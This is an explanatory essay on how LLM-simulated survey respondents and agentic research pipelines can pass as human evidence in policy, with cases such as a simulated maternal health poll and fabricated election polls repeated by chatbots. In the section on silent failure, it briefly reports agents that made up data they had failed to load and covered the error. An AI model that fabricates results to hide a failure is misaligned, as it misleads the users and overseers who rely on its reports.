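# Agentic LLM pipelines in social science and policy: how simulated answers pass as human evidence, and how to catch it

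## What these pipelines do and what counts as evidence about people

Social scientists find out what people think by asking them, and what changes their minds by running experiments. In the past few years, some researchers, pollsters and companies have begun putting the same questions to large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and telling them to answer as a described person would. Newer systems, called *agentic pipelines*, also automate the work around the answers. Language models plan a study, call tools such as a search engine or a statistics package, and pass results from one step to the next with little human review. A single pipeline can write a questionnaire, invent the respondents, analyse their answers and draft the policy brief.

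### From a language model to a simulated population

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Can you come", after which "home" is more likely than "bananas". After "Can you eat", "bananas" is more likely. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A model produces a survey answer in the same way, by generating a plausible continuation of a text that contains a description of a person and a question.

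The same paper, published in *Political Analysis* in 2023, introduced the *silicon sample*. Argyle and colleagues wrote short first-person descriptions of thousands of real participants in large US surveys, had OpenAI's GPT-3 complete the same tasks as those participants, and found that the model's answers reproduced many of the patterns in the human ones. They therefore recommended using silicon samples to explore hypotheses about US politics before running a costly study with people.

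Each of those descriptions is a *persona*. One of them included the lines "Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white. I am male." Asked for four words that describe supporters of the Democratic Party, GPT-3 continued with "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". A model that answers under a persona is a *simulated respondent* (many authors write "synthetic respondent"), and a silicon sample is a set of them. In the standard procedure, which *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) sets out, the researcher treats each call to the model as one draw from the people who fit that persona, and then adds the answers up:

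share in favour = sum over personas of (probability that this persona says yes) × (share of the population that fits this persona)

The second factor can come from a census or a good survey, and can be as accurate as its source. The first comes from the model, and the estimate is only as good as that factor. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) considers a model told to answer as a 30-year-old Midwestern farmer. The model imitates what such a person might say, based on traces in its training text, rather than drawing a farmer from any population.

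A *digital twin* simulates one individual rather than a type of person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines it as a model combined with rich information about a particular person to mimic that person's behaviour. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes how Pew made twins of thousands of members of its American panel. Each twin's prompt held the panellist's demographic traits, voting record and religious attendance, plus 71 items from an earlier political survey. It also held an "expert reflection", a short text in which another model, prompted to write as a social scientist, described what the profile might imply. Even a twin therefore rests partly on inference, because the reflection contains claims about a real person that the person never made. The twin then took the survey one question at a time, and the software added each answer to the prompt before the next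 question.

In a *multi-agent simulation*, the simulated people also influence one another, and the reported result is the collective outcome. In *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents*, Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues (2026) turned 514 German survey respondents into agents. In each of 16 rounds, representing 16 quarters, the agents rated from 1 to 6 their willingness to vote for a party that wants to end sales of new combustion-engine cars. Before each answer, an agent received its persona, its recent answers and the current level of support in its federal state and the country. The software recalculated those levels after each round. One agent, modelled on a 65-year-old woman from Rhineland-Palatinate, began at 2, rose to 4 and dropped to 3 at the end, with a written rationale that cited low trust in government and a tight budget. The agents as a group moved strongly towards the top of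 the scale, even in runs with no outside event. No people were surveyed after the initial survey, so this movement shows only how the simulation behaves, and a new survey would be needed to tell whether Germans' views changed in the same way.

These pipelines are "agentic" because of ordinary code around the model, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the *harness* in *Agentic Large Language Models*. The harness builds the prompts, calls the tools, stores intermediate results and loops through the steps without a person guiding each one. The paper also distinguishes agents that assist a user from agents that interact in simulations of human behaviour. The pipelines discussed here contain both. One set of agents plays the research team and another plays the public, and often the same model plays both.

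### One question from start to finish

Suppose a city is considering a $9 weekday charge for driving into its centre, and an official wants to know whether renters would support it. This example is invented, but Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) studied a similar question in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*. They simulated referendums in Chicago and Houston in which model agents representing local communities voted on 27 combinations of transit fares, sales tax and driver fees such as congestion charges.

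| Stage | What the model does | What a person can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Turns the request into a research question: what share of the city's renters would vote for the charge? | Whether "renters" and "support" mean what the official meant by them |
| Literature search | Finds and summarises studies of congestion charges elsewhere | Whether the studies exist, match their summaries and cover comparable cities |
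| Questionnaire | Writes twelve questions, one of them on support for the charge | Wording, order, missing answer options |
| Personas | Writes 1,000 descriptions of renters from census tables | Whether ages, incomes, districts and car ownership match the census |
| Answers | Generates one completed questionnaire for each persona | Whether answers are complete and consistent; whether they resemble renters' answers, only by asking renters |
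| Analysis | Writes and runs code; 62% of the simulated renters are in favour | Whether the code runs again and gives 62% |
| Report | Writes up the method, charts and findings | Whether every figure matches the analysis and the method section names the source of the answers |
| Policy brief | Cuts the report to a page headed "Most renters back the charge" | Whether the page still mentions that the renters were simulated |
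| Decision | Supplies a recommendation, or nothing; the council votes | Where the 62% came from, if anybody asks |

Most of these checks can be done in an afternoon with the pipeline's own files and public records, but checking the answers requires answers from actual renters. A careful reviewer who did every other check in the right-hand column could be satisfied without that one, because the studies exist, the personas match the census and the code gives 62% every time.

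Mistakes at one stage in the table also carry into later stages. *SurveyWeave* (2026), which presents a system for writing literature reviews, warns that a fixed sequence of steps lets early errors become permanent and limit later decisions. If the search finds mostly cities where residents are used to an existing charge, the questionnaire may open with the benefits those cities report, and all 1,000 simulated renters then get that opening. *SurveyWeave* addresses this by having agents review one another's work and reopen earlier decisions. That should help with a lopsided literature search, but it does much less for the answers, because the reviewing agent has no renters to consult either.

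The simulated referendums have the same gap. Yan and colleagues compared their agents' votes with the recommendations of a conventional travel-demand model and found broad agreement, except that the agents' votes were less favorable to taxes. This compares one model with another, so we still do not know how the people of Chicago would vote on the 27 packages.

### What makes an answer evidence about people

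*Human-subject evidence* is data that researchers obtain by observing or questioning real people. Reality alone isn't enough, though, since a thousand real people who clicked on an advert may resemble nobody else. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) explains the stricter standard: the organisation starts from a list of all US home addresses, picks some at random and writes to them by post, and nobody can sign themselves up. Because chance did the picking, and in a known way, statisticians can work out how far chance alone is likely to have pushed the result off. For a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen people, the usual 95% margin of error is about

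1.96 × √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

With 62% in favour among 1,000 real renters, that gives 3 percentage points either way.

Real polls have other errors that this formula leaves out. Some people don't reply, and pollsters use judgement when they reweight the answers to compensate. The Straits Times' *It’s called ‘silicon sampling’ and it’s going to ruin public opinion polling* reports that in 2016 Nate Cohn of The New York Times gave five pollsters the same raw data and got results five points apart. A published poll is therefore already partly the output of a model, but that model adjusts answers people gave, and other pollsters can adjust the same answers differently.

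Statistical software will also report a margin of error of 3 points for 1,000 simulated renters, and the margin can easily be shrunk to 0.3 points by simulating 100,000. It correctly describes how closely another run of the same model, with personas drawn the same way, would reproduce the 62%. But the formula doesn't include the distance between the model's average and the renters' average, and generating more answers doesn't reduce that distance. As Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) points out, two identical human surveys should agree within known bounds, but there is no such guarantee when models take the survey. When Pew gave two models the same questionnaire and the same panellists' profiles, 70% of one simulated public was dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 100% of the other.

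An experiment estimates a *treatment effect*, the difference in outcome that an intervention causes. Suppose the city wants to know whether support rises when people hear that the revenue would pay for more frequent buses. For a single renter, the effect is her support after reading a sentence about the buses minus what her support would have been had she not read it. Nobody can observe both, so researchers randomly assign half the people to a treatment group that reads the sentence and half to a control group that doesn't. On average the two groups are alike in everything else, so the gap in support between them estimates the average effect. If 500 real renters in each group produce a gap of 7 points, the margin of error on that gap is around 6 points, and the true effect could be anything from about 1 point to 13.

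A pipeline can run this experiment too, and it can show both versions to the identical persona, which no human study can do. This cleanly measures the effect of the sentence on the model's output. The claim that renters would respond in the same way needs separate support.

### Silent failure

Some software failures are easy to notice. When a program *crashes*, it stops with an error message and the official gets no number. When a *task fails*, the run ends but the work is plainly missing or wrong. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents can rediscover published findings, describes agents that write the scripts for an experiment and then stop without running it. An *invented citation* is harder to spot because the text around it reads normally, but the error is in one place and a reader can check it in a library catalogue within minutes.

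A *silent failure* is a run that finishes normally and yields a plausible result that does not support the conclusion drawn from it. In the congestion-charge example, every stage can work as designed, and 62% of the simulated renters did favour the charge. The mistake is to conclude from this that "most renters back the charge", and no stage of the pipeline tests that inference.

The term also has a narrower technical use. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) apply it to tool calls that appear to succeed but leave out some of the information without alerting the agent or the user. They studied biology tools and found that these gaps carry through into scientific outputs that look valid. In the city's case, a census tool could return half the districts without a warning, and the pipeline would then produce 1,000 well-written personas from that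 half. A failure that does produce an error can also become silent if the agent covers it up. *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on improving agents' instructions, reports agents that hit an error and made up the data they had failed to load, with phrases such as "Let's assume the file contains...".

Agents don't catch these problems themselves because they mostly miss their own mistakes in any kind of work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that software-writing agents overlooked the error in their own reasoning in 76% of cases and still solved 72% of their tasks, because a failing test or an error message exposed what they had missed. Agents doing science both missed their mistakes and failed to fix them. Mistakes are even harder to catch in a pipeline that simulates renters, because a persona that misrepresents a renter still produces a completed questionnaire,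 without the kind of error that misusing a code library would trigger.

### Why people use simulation anyway

Surveys are expensive and slow. In her slides on simulated respondents, Gligorić, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, puts the cost of a four-week survey at $20,000. An article in The Conway Daily Sun cites a provider that charges tens of thousands of dollars for ten minutes with 1,000 people, and adds that costs rise as response rates fall, because pollsters must contact more people for each reply. *No Humans Were Harmed in the Making of This Paper*, a student prize essay by Qu at MIT, notes that one of Argyle's experiments with simulated respondents cost $29 and was equivalent to surveying over 2,000 people. Studies that would take months with people can finish in hours when simulated, and anyone can rerun them with a different price or income level.

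Some tests are also impossible or unethical to run on people. Qu's examples are abolishing affirmative action in college admissions and halving the number of skilled-worker visas. Established methods can be inaccurate too. Yan and colleagues cite a finding that demand forecasts for about 85% of rail projects were off by more than 20%. An official with no survey budget and traffic forecasts this unreliable has a fair reason to be curious about a $29 tool.

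These arguments support two different uses. In the first, researchers run a simulation before a human study to try out question wording, pick which messages to test and estimate how many people to recruit. Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, quotes the Stanford researcher Luke Hewitt, who says he would simulate an experiment on climate attitudes or vaccine trust before running it, to augment his intuition. If the simulation is wrong, researchers lose some time and can correct it with the human data. In the second use, simulation replaces a study nobody can run. Simulation is most needed here, but there will never be human data to correct it. Qu endorses both uses in the same sentence. The first seems to me to avoid most of the danger, but the second needs far more justification than low cost and speed.

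Both uses are current in 2026. For pretesting, *Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source platform that lets people without technical training try out questionnaires on virtual populations. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) notes that marketing researchers have proposed silicon samples mainly for such early stages. Policy work goes beyond pretesting. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) simulates how adults with different skills would judge Canada's national AI strategy, and lists earlier simulations of a universal basic income among more than 10,000 agents and of campaigns against vaccine hesitancy. Political campaigns can now consider focus groups made up entirely of synthetic voters, which Karpas (2026) discusses in the podcast *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*. Some simulated results have already reached the public as ordinary polling. The Straits Times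 describes an Axios story on maternal health that did not originally mention that its "findings" about trust in doctors came from a computer simulation.

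## How simulated answers end up in a policy file

A reader can tell from the pipeline's own files that an answer was simulated, because the prompt describes the person to imitate and the log records which model replied. A council paper that cites the result six months later may contain none of this, even if nobody lied. People shorten material when they pass it on, and they can drop the word "simulated" from a sentence about renters without making it read any worse.

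### What drops out at each hand-off

In the invented congestion-charge study, 62% of 1,000 simulated renters favoured a $9 charge. The result changes hands five times on its way to the council.

| Hand-off | What the next person receives | What tends to drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Model output to dataset | A spreadsheet with 1,000 rows and columns for age, district, income and answer | The prompts, the model's name and version, and any sign that a row is a persona, unless somebody adds a column for it |
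| Dataset to report | Percentages, charts and a method section | The individual answers, and the word "simulated" once the text settles into "respondents" |
| Report to news story | Two or three findings and the name of the body that published them | The method section, and often the firm that ran the simulation |
| News story to policy brief | One sentence and a link to the story | The report itself, since the source is now a news outlet |
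| Brief to decision | "Most renters back the charge" | The link |

Saving model output as a dataset does more damage than it seems to, because a table of simulated answers has the same shape as a table of human ones, statistical software processes both the same way, and the two are easy to combine. According to Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*, the polling firm Public Sentiment Institute combined them in early 2026, when it "boosted" an online sample of 373 real respondents with 114 AI agents. Agents made up nearly a quarter of the combined sample. Anyone with the file can remove the agents and recompute the result if a column marks them, but this is impossible from the final percentage alone.

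People further along the chain can still find out where the number came from, but it takes more and more effort. A reporter with the full report can put the word "simulated" back in. An official with the brief has to follow its link to the news story, find the story's link to the report, and read through to the report's method note. If the number is believable, it gives her no reason to do that.

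Simulated answers can also enter a dataset without the researcher's knowledge. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth showed this in a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, using AI agents that passed as human survey-takers. He later told *Mother Jones* that at least 4 percent of the responses in an experiment on a major survey platform were nonhuman.

### The maternal health poll

The best-documented case began with Heartland Forward, a nonprofit policy organisation in Bentonville, Arkansas. On 19 March 2026 its maternal health centre, which the investor and philanthropist Olivia Walton founded, launched a campaign to halve US maternal mortality within five years. The launch included a policy paper and what Heartland Forward called a new national poll.

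The poll's numbers came from Aaru, a start-up that uses AI agents in place of respondents. Semafor's *AI startup Aaru uses chatbots instead of humans for political polls* describes the method as of the 2024 election campaign. Aaru gave each agent hundreds of personality traits and let it gather information online to mimic the media diet of the person it imitated. A political poll usually used about 5,000 agents, took at most 90 seconds, and cost less than a tenth as much as a human survey.

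Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), a short sheet of key findings, reports that 88% of Americans view maternal mortality as a serious problem, 78.8% support more federal money to reduce it and 79.2% support paid maternity leave from employers. The sheet calls its simulated respondents "Americans" or "respondents" throughout. Only a closing passage about Aaru explains that the firm simulates thousands of individuals from demographic and behavioural data. The sheet doesn't state how many individuals Aaru simulated, which model it used or how it worded the questions. It also claims that Aaru's approach, unlike traditional polling, is free of bias, respondent fatigue and interviewer effects. Simulated respondents don't get tired and no interviewer can influence them, but a model has biases of its own, and Silver Bulletin calls it preposterous to suggest otherwise.

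"Respondents" is most misleading where the sheet covers personal experience. According to the sheet, nearly 60% of respondents report that they or someone close to them had complications in pregnancy or childbirth, and the share in rural communities is 67.7%. Simulated respondents have no such experiences to report, so these percentages are a model's guesses at what people with such profiles would report. Heartland Forward's press release *New National Research Finds Americans Ready to Act on Maternal Health* (2026) presents the overall figure as the share of Americans who report such experience, to support the claim that the crisis affects communities nationwide. A health department that planned rural services around the 67.7% would be treating a guess as a measurement of need.

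Heartland Forward disclosed the simulation on the first day, but only in a note near the end of the release, which has a section headed "A Clear National Mandate". In the note, it says that Aaru used a "large-scale simulation-based polling methodology", but describes the work as "surveying" adults across the country, with oversamples in nine Southern states. In an ordinary poll, oversampling means interviewing extra people from a small group to make its results less noisy. Here it presumably means that Aaru generated extra agents. A reader who had never heard of Aaru could finish the note believing that the company had surveyed adults with some modern technique. The web page that introduces the findings, Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll Key Findings*, refers to "a new national poll" and doesn't mention simulation.

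Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026), an interview with the centre's founder published the same day, cited findings by Aaru that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. The original version named Aaru but, as Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* recounts, presented the findings as research on the views of American adults. Axios later added "an AI simulation research firm" after Aaru's name and an editor's note about the change. The note is undated but was in place by early April, when Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht described it in a New York Times essay that The Straits Times reprinted.

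The update changed the description of the firm but not the claim. In the current text, Aaru's findings still "show that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses". Weatherby and Recht object that no AI survey can establish this. The claim also differs from Heartland Forward's sheet, which has 52.6% trusting physicians and 52.1% trusting nurses, in a passage about which messengers the public would believe on maternal health. That is different from trusting one's own doctor, and the words "their own" don't appear in the sheet. If the model's average is three points too high, there is no majority, and the two models that Pew gave the same panellists' profiles were 30 points apart on one question.

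Axios repeated the numbers twelve days later in *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026). This story credits the nonprofit with the finding that 88% of Americans recognise maternal mortality as a serious issue, and "Heartland's data" with the finding that more than two-thirds support increased federal funding, Medicaid expansion and paid leave. It mentions neither Aaru nor simulation, and it carries no editor's note. Because the note on the first story is undated, we can't tell whether Axios had already corrected that story when it published the second. The correction appears only on the first story, so readers of the Arkansas story have no reason to look for it.

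The Arkansas story also shows how close such a figure can come to a policy decision. Arkansas is the only state that hasn't extended Medicaid coverage after birth from 60 days to a year. A few paragraphs below the 88%, state representative Aaron Pilkington tells Axios that he is interested in bringing a one-year coverage bill back to lawmakers in 2027. His interest evidently predates the poll, since he wants to bring the bill back, and nothing suggests that Aaru's figures influenced him. But a legislative aide collecting material for that bill would find simulated public support for it in the same short article as the proposal itself.

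In July the campaign paid for a poll of actual people. KAConsulting, Kellyanne Conway's firm, surveyed 1,001 registered voters between 12 and 16 July, with a margin of error of 3 points. Axios' *Americans find common ground on moms and babies* (2026) gives these details in a methodology paragraph, which the March stories lack. In the poll, 77% of voters said that maternal health in America needs to improve, and 13 of 15 policy proposals had the support of at least 80%. These results point in the same direction as Aaru's simulation, so its finding of broad support may be roughly right. They don't confirm any particular March figure, because Axios reports different questions. The 77% rose to 86% after voters heard some facts about maternal deaths. Answers on this subject evidently depend a good deal on what people have just heard, so a fair test of the March figures would need to use Aaru's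 wording.

The simulation seems to have changed very little in the proposals themselves. The main text of Heartland Forward's policy paper, *A Call to Action* (2026), doesn't use Aaru's figures. It draws on mortality statistics and on studies of real families, such as a North Carolina study in which children randomly assigned to a programme of nurse home visits had 37% less emergency medical care by the age of two. The political claim that the public wants these measures came from the simulation, and Heartland Forward's president, Angie Cooper, said in the release that it was "clear now the public is ready for action". *Olivia and Tom Walton pledge $100M for national campaign* (DeMillo, 2026) reports that in September the Waltons announced a five-year gift of $100 million to the initiative. There is little reason to credit the poll with the gift, since Olivia Walton had founded the centre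 behind the campaign before the results came out.

### Fabricated polls and the chatbots that repeated them

Two scandals in the 2026 midterm campaign show how far poll numbers can spread when nobody was polled. Both firms fabricated their results, and no evidence has emerged that either used a language model. The cases matter here because news desks, aggregators and chatbots that pass on an invented poll without checking it will pass on a simulated one too.

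In August an obscure company, Median Strategies, shared fake election poll numbers and then retracted them. Traugott (2026), in *Reading the 2026 Polls*, writes that fake data had by then entered coverage of races that included a Wisconsin primary and the Nevada governor's race. PBS's *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* explains why a poll from an unknown firm with no stated method often doesn't arouse suspicion. Pollsters commonly publish results with minimal information about how they ran the survey, what they asked or who was behind it, and many election polls come from campaigns and political committees with a stake in the race. A midterm primary may also have few or no independent polls for comparison. This kind of fraud predates chatbots. In 2010 the blog Daily Kos said that the firm Research 2000 had supplied it with fraudulent polling.

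Wedgewood Polls lasted longer. It appeared in June 2026 with a poll of the Louisiana Senate primary and released general-election polls into the autumn. Several major *aggregators*, including The New York Times, VoteHub, Decision Desk HQ and FiftyPlusOne, picked up its numbers. Aggregators collect the polls on each race and typically average them. On 15 October Wedgewood shared raw data with FiftyPlusOne, which investigated and asked the firm for comment. On 20 October Wedgewood admitted that it had fabricated survey data and that most of its releases had no real data behind them. Decision Desk HQ then removed 17 Wedgewood polls.

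By that time the numbers were also appearing in chatbot answers, which Innovating for the Public Good (2026) counted in *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers*. Since 24 July, the organisation and Dewey Square Group had been putting common voter questions about 63 competitive races for the House, the Senate and governorships to seven platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, Google's AI Mode and ordinary Google Search. By 20 October they had collected 151,872 answers. Of these, 869 quoted a Wedgewood poll as a data point, and such answers appeared on 83 of the 85 days of collection.

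That is about six answers in every thousand, but the total includes 48 races in which no Wedgewood number appeared, so the fake numbers were more common in answers about the other 15. Of 122 answers about the Georgia races, 34 described Wedgewood's poll as the most recent and 23 mentioned its sample size. None of the answers the group reviewed raised doubts about the pollster. Copilot repeated Wedgewood's figures in 298 answers, ChatGPT in 258, Claude in 147, Perplexity in 79, Google Search in 41, AI Mode in 33 and Gemini in 13. These are preliminary counts from the group's newsletter, ahead of a fuller report in November. They end on the day of the admission, so they don't show how quickly the platforms dropped the numbers.

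The chatbots in the collection took Wedgewood's figures from aggregators, and none cited Wedgewood's own website. Of the 869 answers, 481 cited 270toWin, 465 cited Pollsmax and 261 cited RealClearPolling, with some citing more than one. A voter who distrusted a chatbot and checked two of these sites might have found the same figure on both and taken that as confirmation, even though both figures came from Wedgewood, which had made them up.

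Even FiftyPlusOne, which exposed the firm, was a source for 97 of the answers. It had already decided to leave simulated polls out of its collection, and *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* gives a good statistical reason. Different pollsters make partly different mistakes, so averaging their polls cancels some of the error. Ten simulated polls from the same model would share its errors, and averaging would preserve them. But this rule works only on firms that declare what they did. Wedgewood was caught only because somebody looked at raw data, four months after its first poll. A silicon sample might pass that inspection more easily than a crude fabrication, because a model can fill in thousands of complete and consistent questionnaires.

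### Why nobody downstream notices

Simulated answers usually sound right, which can mislead the people who evaluate them. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of language models in social simulation, uses the term *fluency fallacy* for human evaluators' failure to tell valid decisions by simulated agents from invalid ones when each comes with a fluent justification. The idea draws on older work in psychology, which holds that people treat a statement as more likely to be true when it is easy to take in. The review links the fallacy to *automation bias*, the tendency to trust automated systems too much and accept their output with little scrutiny.

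Taillandier and colleagues also propose a way to measure the fallacy. Evaluators score how plausible each simulated decision seems, from 0 to 1, and an independent check establishes which decisions were valid. Then

fluency fallacy index = 1 − AUC

AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen valid decision has a higher plausibility score than a randomly chosen invalid one. Suppose a reviewer gives two valid decisions 0.9 and 0.7, and two invalid ones 0.8 and 0.6. The valid decision scores higher in three of the four possible valid-invalid pairs, so AUC is 0.75 and the index, which is 1 minus AUC, is 0.25. A reviewer who can't tell valid decisions from invalid ones will average an index of 0.5. An index clearly above 0.5 means that the invalid decisions tended to sound better than the valid ones.

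The review, which has been submitted to a journal, contains no measurements with this index, so the fluency fallacy is for now a plausible hypothesis that builds on respected earlier work. The formula also shows why the problem is so hard in a policy file. Calculating the index requires an independent check of which answers were valid, and an official who had such a check wouldn't have to judge the answers by how they sound.

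According to Taillandier and colleagues, the fallacy is most pronounced where the material is complex and can seldom be checked against facts, as in policy deliberation, where outcomes arrive too late to expose an error. They also suspect that subject experts with no background in simulation may be especially susceptible, because these experts focus on whether a persona seems realistic. A housing specialist on the city's staff would fit that description. She would recognise the simulated renters' complaints about parking and late buses, since the model learned them from texts about renters like the ones she deals with.

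One remedy in the review is to judge a simulation by its votes, transfers and other recorded actions, with the written justifications removed. This should help with agents that trade or travel in a simulated city. It does less for a poll, because readers see only the percentages, without any prose from the agents, and the format itself persuades them. Heartland Forward's sheet has figures to one decimal place, a gender gap of 14.9 points and comparisons between regions, all of which people associate with careful fieldwork. Taillandier and colleagues use the term "physics washing" for a related effect in simulations, where a rigorous physical environment, such as a realistic road network, can lend credibility to agents whose behaviour nobody has validated. Personas that match the census exactly may do the same for a simulated survey.

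A believable result also gives people less reason to check it. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an opinion piece in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, argues that simulated voters would be fairly harmless if they gave ridiculous answers. If a large majority of Aaru's agents had distrusted doctors and nurses, somebody at Axios would probably have asked who the respondents were. The reported finding was that a majority trusts them, which most readers already assume.

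Even a suspicious reader will often have nothing to compare the number with. In a close Senate race, several pollsters ask nearly the same question within weeks of one another, and the election then shows how accurate they were. Wedgewood went undetected for four months despite those comparatively strong checks. Hardly anyone polls renters in one city about a $9 charge, and those who can afford to have less need for a simulation.

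The council's decision doesn't test the finding either. Mother Jones imagines a soda company that surveys simulated customers about regular and cherry cola. If the company promotes cherry because of their answers and it doesn't sell, the company has at least a hint that something was wrong. The city has no comparable check. If the council adopts the charge and traffic falls by a tenth, the city learns how drivers respond to a price, but not whether 62% of renters were in favour beforehand. If renters protest outside city hall, that is also consistent with the finding, because the other 38% of a large city's renters is still a lot of people. If the council rejects the charge, the number is filed away untested.

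### What is on record and what people fear

Businesses are the best-documented users. Silver Bulletin names McDonald's and the consultancy EY among Aaru's current clients. The Straits Times describes a partnership in which Gallup and the start-up Simile create 1,000 digital twins for clients, and another in which the pharmacy chain CVS uses Simile to answer questions about its customers. These companies know that they are buying simulations rather than interviews, but outsiders cannot see whether the results are still labelled as simulated when the research department presents them to the board.

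The clearest case in public policy is Heartland Forward, which commissioned a simulation and knowingly published it as a poll. Academic researchers have also simulated public responses to transport taxes, a basic income and Canada's AI strategy, but they presented this work as simulation. There is no documented case of a government agency mistaking simulated answers for real ones and relying on them.

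It is harder to tell how much election campaigns use simulated voters. Aaru was running simulated political polls in 2024, and researchers have since written guidance on when a party may use simulated focus groups. John Hagner, a Democratic pollster, told Silver Bulletin that he had seen presentations of early experiments, but that if campaigns were using the method, "people are keeping it incredibly quiet". Silver Bulletin adds that Republicans may be more willing to use it. Campaigns keep most of their research secret anyway, so their silence doesn't show whether many of them use simulated voters or none do.

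*Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, a position paper, warns that people will deploy unvalidated simulators too early in high-stakes fields, and lists policy analysis and epidemiology among the areas where simulations are spreading. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a Syracuse University professor who has tracked campaign technology since 1996, worries that leaders will ask an AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public. She told Karpas that the shared reality this loop creates has something artificial at its core. The maternal health poll contains the beginnings of such a loop, since an organisation used agents' answers to tell Americans that they were united. Nobody has shown that any American changed their mind as a result.

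No public decision is known to have rested on simulated answers that officials mistook for human ones. That isn't very reassuring, because I don't think such a case would be very likely to come to light. Decisions have several grounds, briefs rarely record how their numbers were produced, and an official who believed a figure came from people would have no reason to report it. Critics could trace the Axios claim to Aaru within weeks because the story named the firm and linked to material that mentioned simulation. If Heartland Forward had left out that closing note, the 88% would have looked like any other poll result from an advocacy nonprofit.

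## Deciding what a simulated result can be claimed to show

Heartland Forward's 88% figure would have been harmless as a guess to be checked with a survey, but presenting it as a measurement requires much better evidence. So anyone who runs or reads about a simulation first has to decide what kind of claim the result is meant to support.

### Four claims from one number

The 62% of simulated renters who favoured the invented congestion charge could end up in a policy brief as any of the following.

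| Claim | How the brief would put it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | "Renters may favour the charge, so a survey is worth paying for" | A study of real renters to follow, and little harm if the guess is wrong |
| Forecast | "We expect a survey of renters to find about 62% in favour" | A record of forecasts on similar questions whose answers the model had not seen, compared with a simple guess |
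| Replacement for human data | "62% of renters favour the charge" | Grounds for thinking the error is small on this question, in this city, for every group the brief compares |
| Explanation of a mechanism | "Renters came round because their neighbours did" | A test that rival explanations would fail, and evidence that people behave the same way |

The same simulated result can be used as a forecast, which someone is expected to check against human data, or as a replacement for that data. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, calls these two uses *prediction* and *substitution*. A prediction succeeds if the simulated results match what people turn out to do. A substitution must also capture the process by which people arrive at their answers. The paper's abstract accepts simulations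 as a source of hypotheses and forecasts, but not as evidence about people unless researchers have stated and tested the assumptions that would justify that use.

What researchers can claim also depends on how much the simulated people differ from one another. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026), which presents a platform for automating such studies, found that its agents' answers varied 20 to 300 times less than people's. An average can still be accurate despite this, but an estimate of how many renters would be angry enough to block a road can't be, because it depends on the extremes. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* found that fewer than half of the representative studies it reviewed explicitly assessed this variation. It recommends that researchers whose agents vary too little make only qualitative claims about the group as a whole.

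### How good the forecasts are

The best evidence for forecasting comes from a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. All 70 were preregistered, meaning the original researchers had recorded their plans in advance. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond to each experiment's materials, then compared the simulated answers between conditions as they would with human answers. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at r = 0.85, at least as well as human forecasts did. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, whose results could not have been in the training text, so GPT-4 can't have predicted them by remembering the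 results.

The final version appeared in *Nature* in July 2026 with Ashokkumar as lead author. It covers 469 effects and almost 120,000 participants, and the correlation remained high for studies that were not yet public at the model's training cutoff. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, highlights its finding that combined model and human forecasts were more accurate than either alone. This is probably because people and models make partly different mistakes. The finding supports giving a model's forecast to a team of experts much more strongly than it supports replacing the team.

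But a correlation doesn't measure the size of the effects. It measures how closely the pairs of simulated and real effects follow a straight line, so a forecaster who doubled every effect would still score 1. GPT-4's estimates were, on average, about twice as large as the real effects. This hardly matters to a city that only wants to know which of two messages works better, but it matters a lot when the city decides how many people to include in a study. If the simulation predicts that the sentence about buses will raise support by 7 points and the true figure is 3.5, the study needs four times as many people as the prediction implies to detect the effect reliably. La Nueva España's *Inteligencia artificial y encuestas electorales* (2026) makes the same point about the size of effects in Spanish elections, where a few votes can decide a province's last seat. Users could halve GPT-4's estimates,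 but the factor of two is an average over these experiments and may not hold for another model or topic.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of study. taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* reports that the model's forecasts were considerably less accurate for 15 very large studies, though experts' pooled forecasts were about as accurate as the model's there. Cui and colleagues tested models on 156 psychology and management experiments and found a correlation of roughly 0.5.

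A forecast should also beat a simpler way of guessing. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the working paper's scores on a correlation measure adjusted for measurement error. GPT-4 scored 91%, but ordinary people recruited online scored 84%, so much of what it predicted was fairly obvious. Anthis and colleagues add that the working paper didn't report GPT-4's accuracy on the effects that people found hard to predict. Researchers would most want help with those effects.

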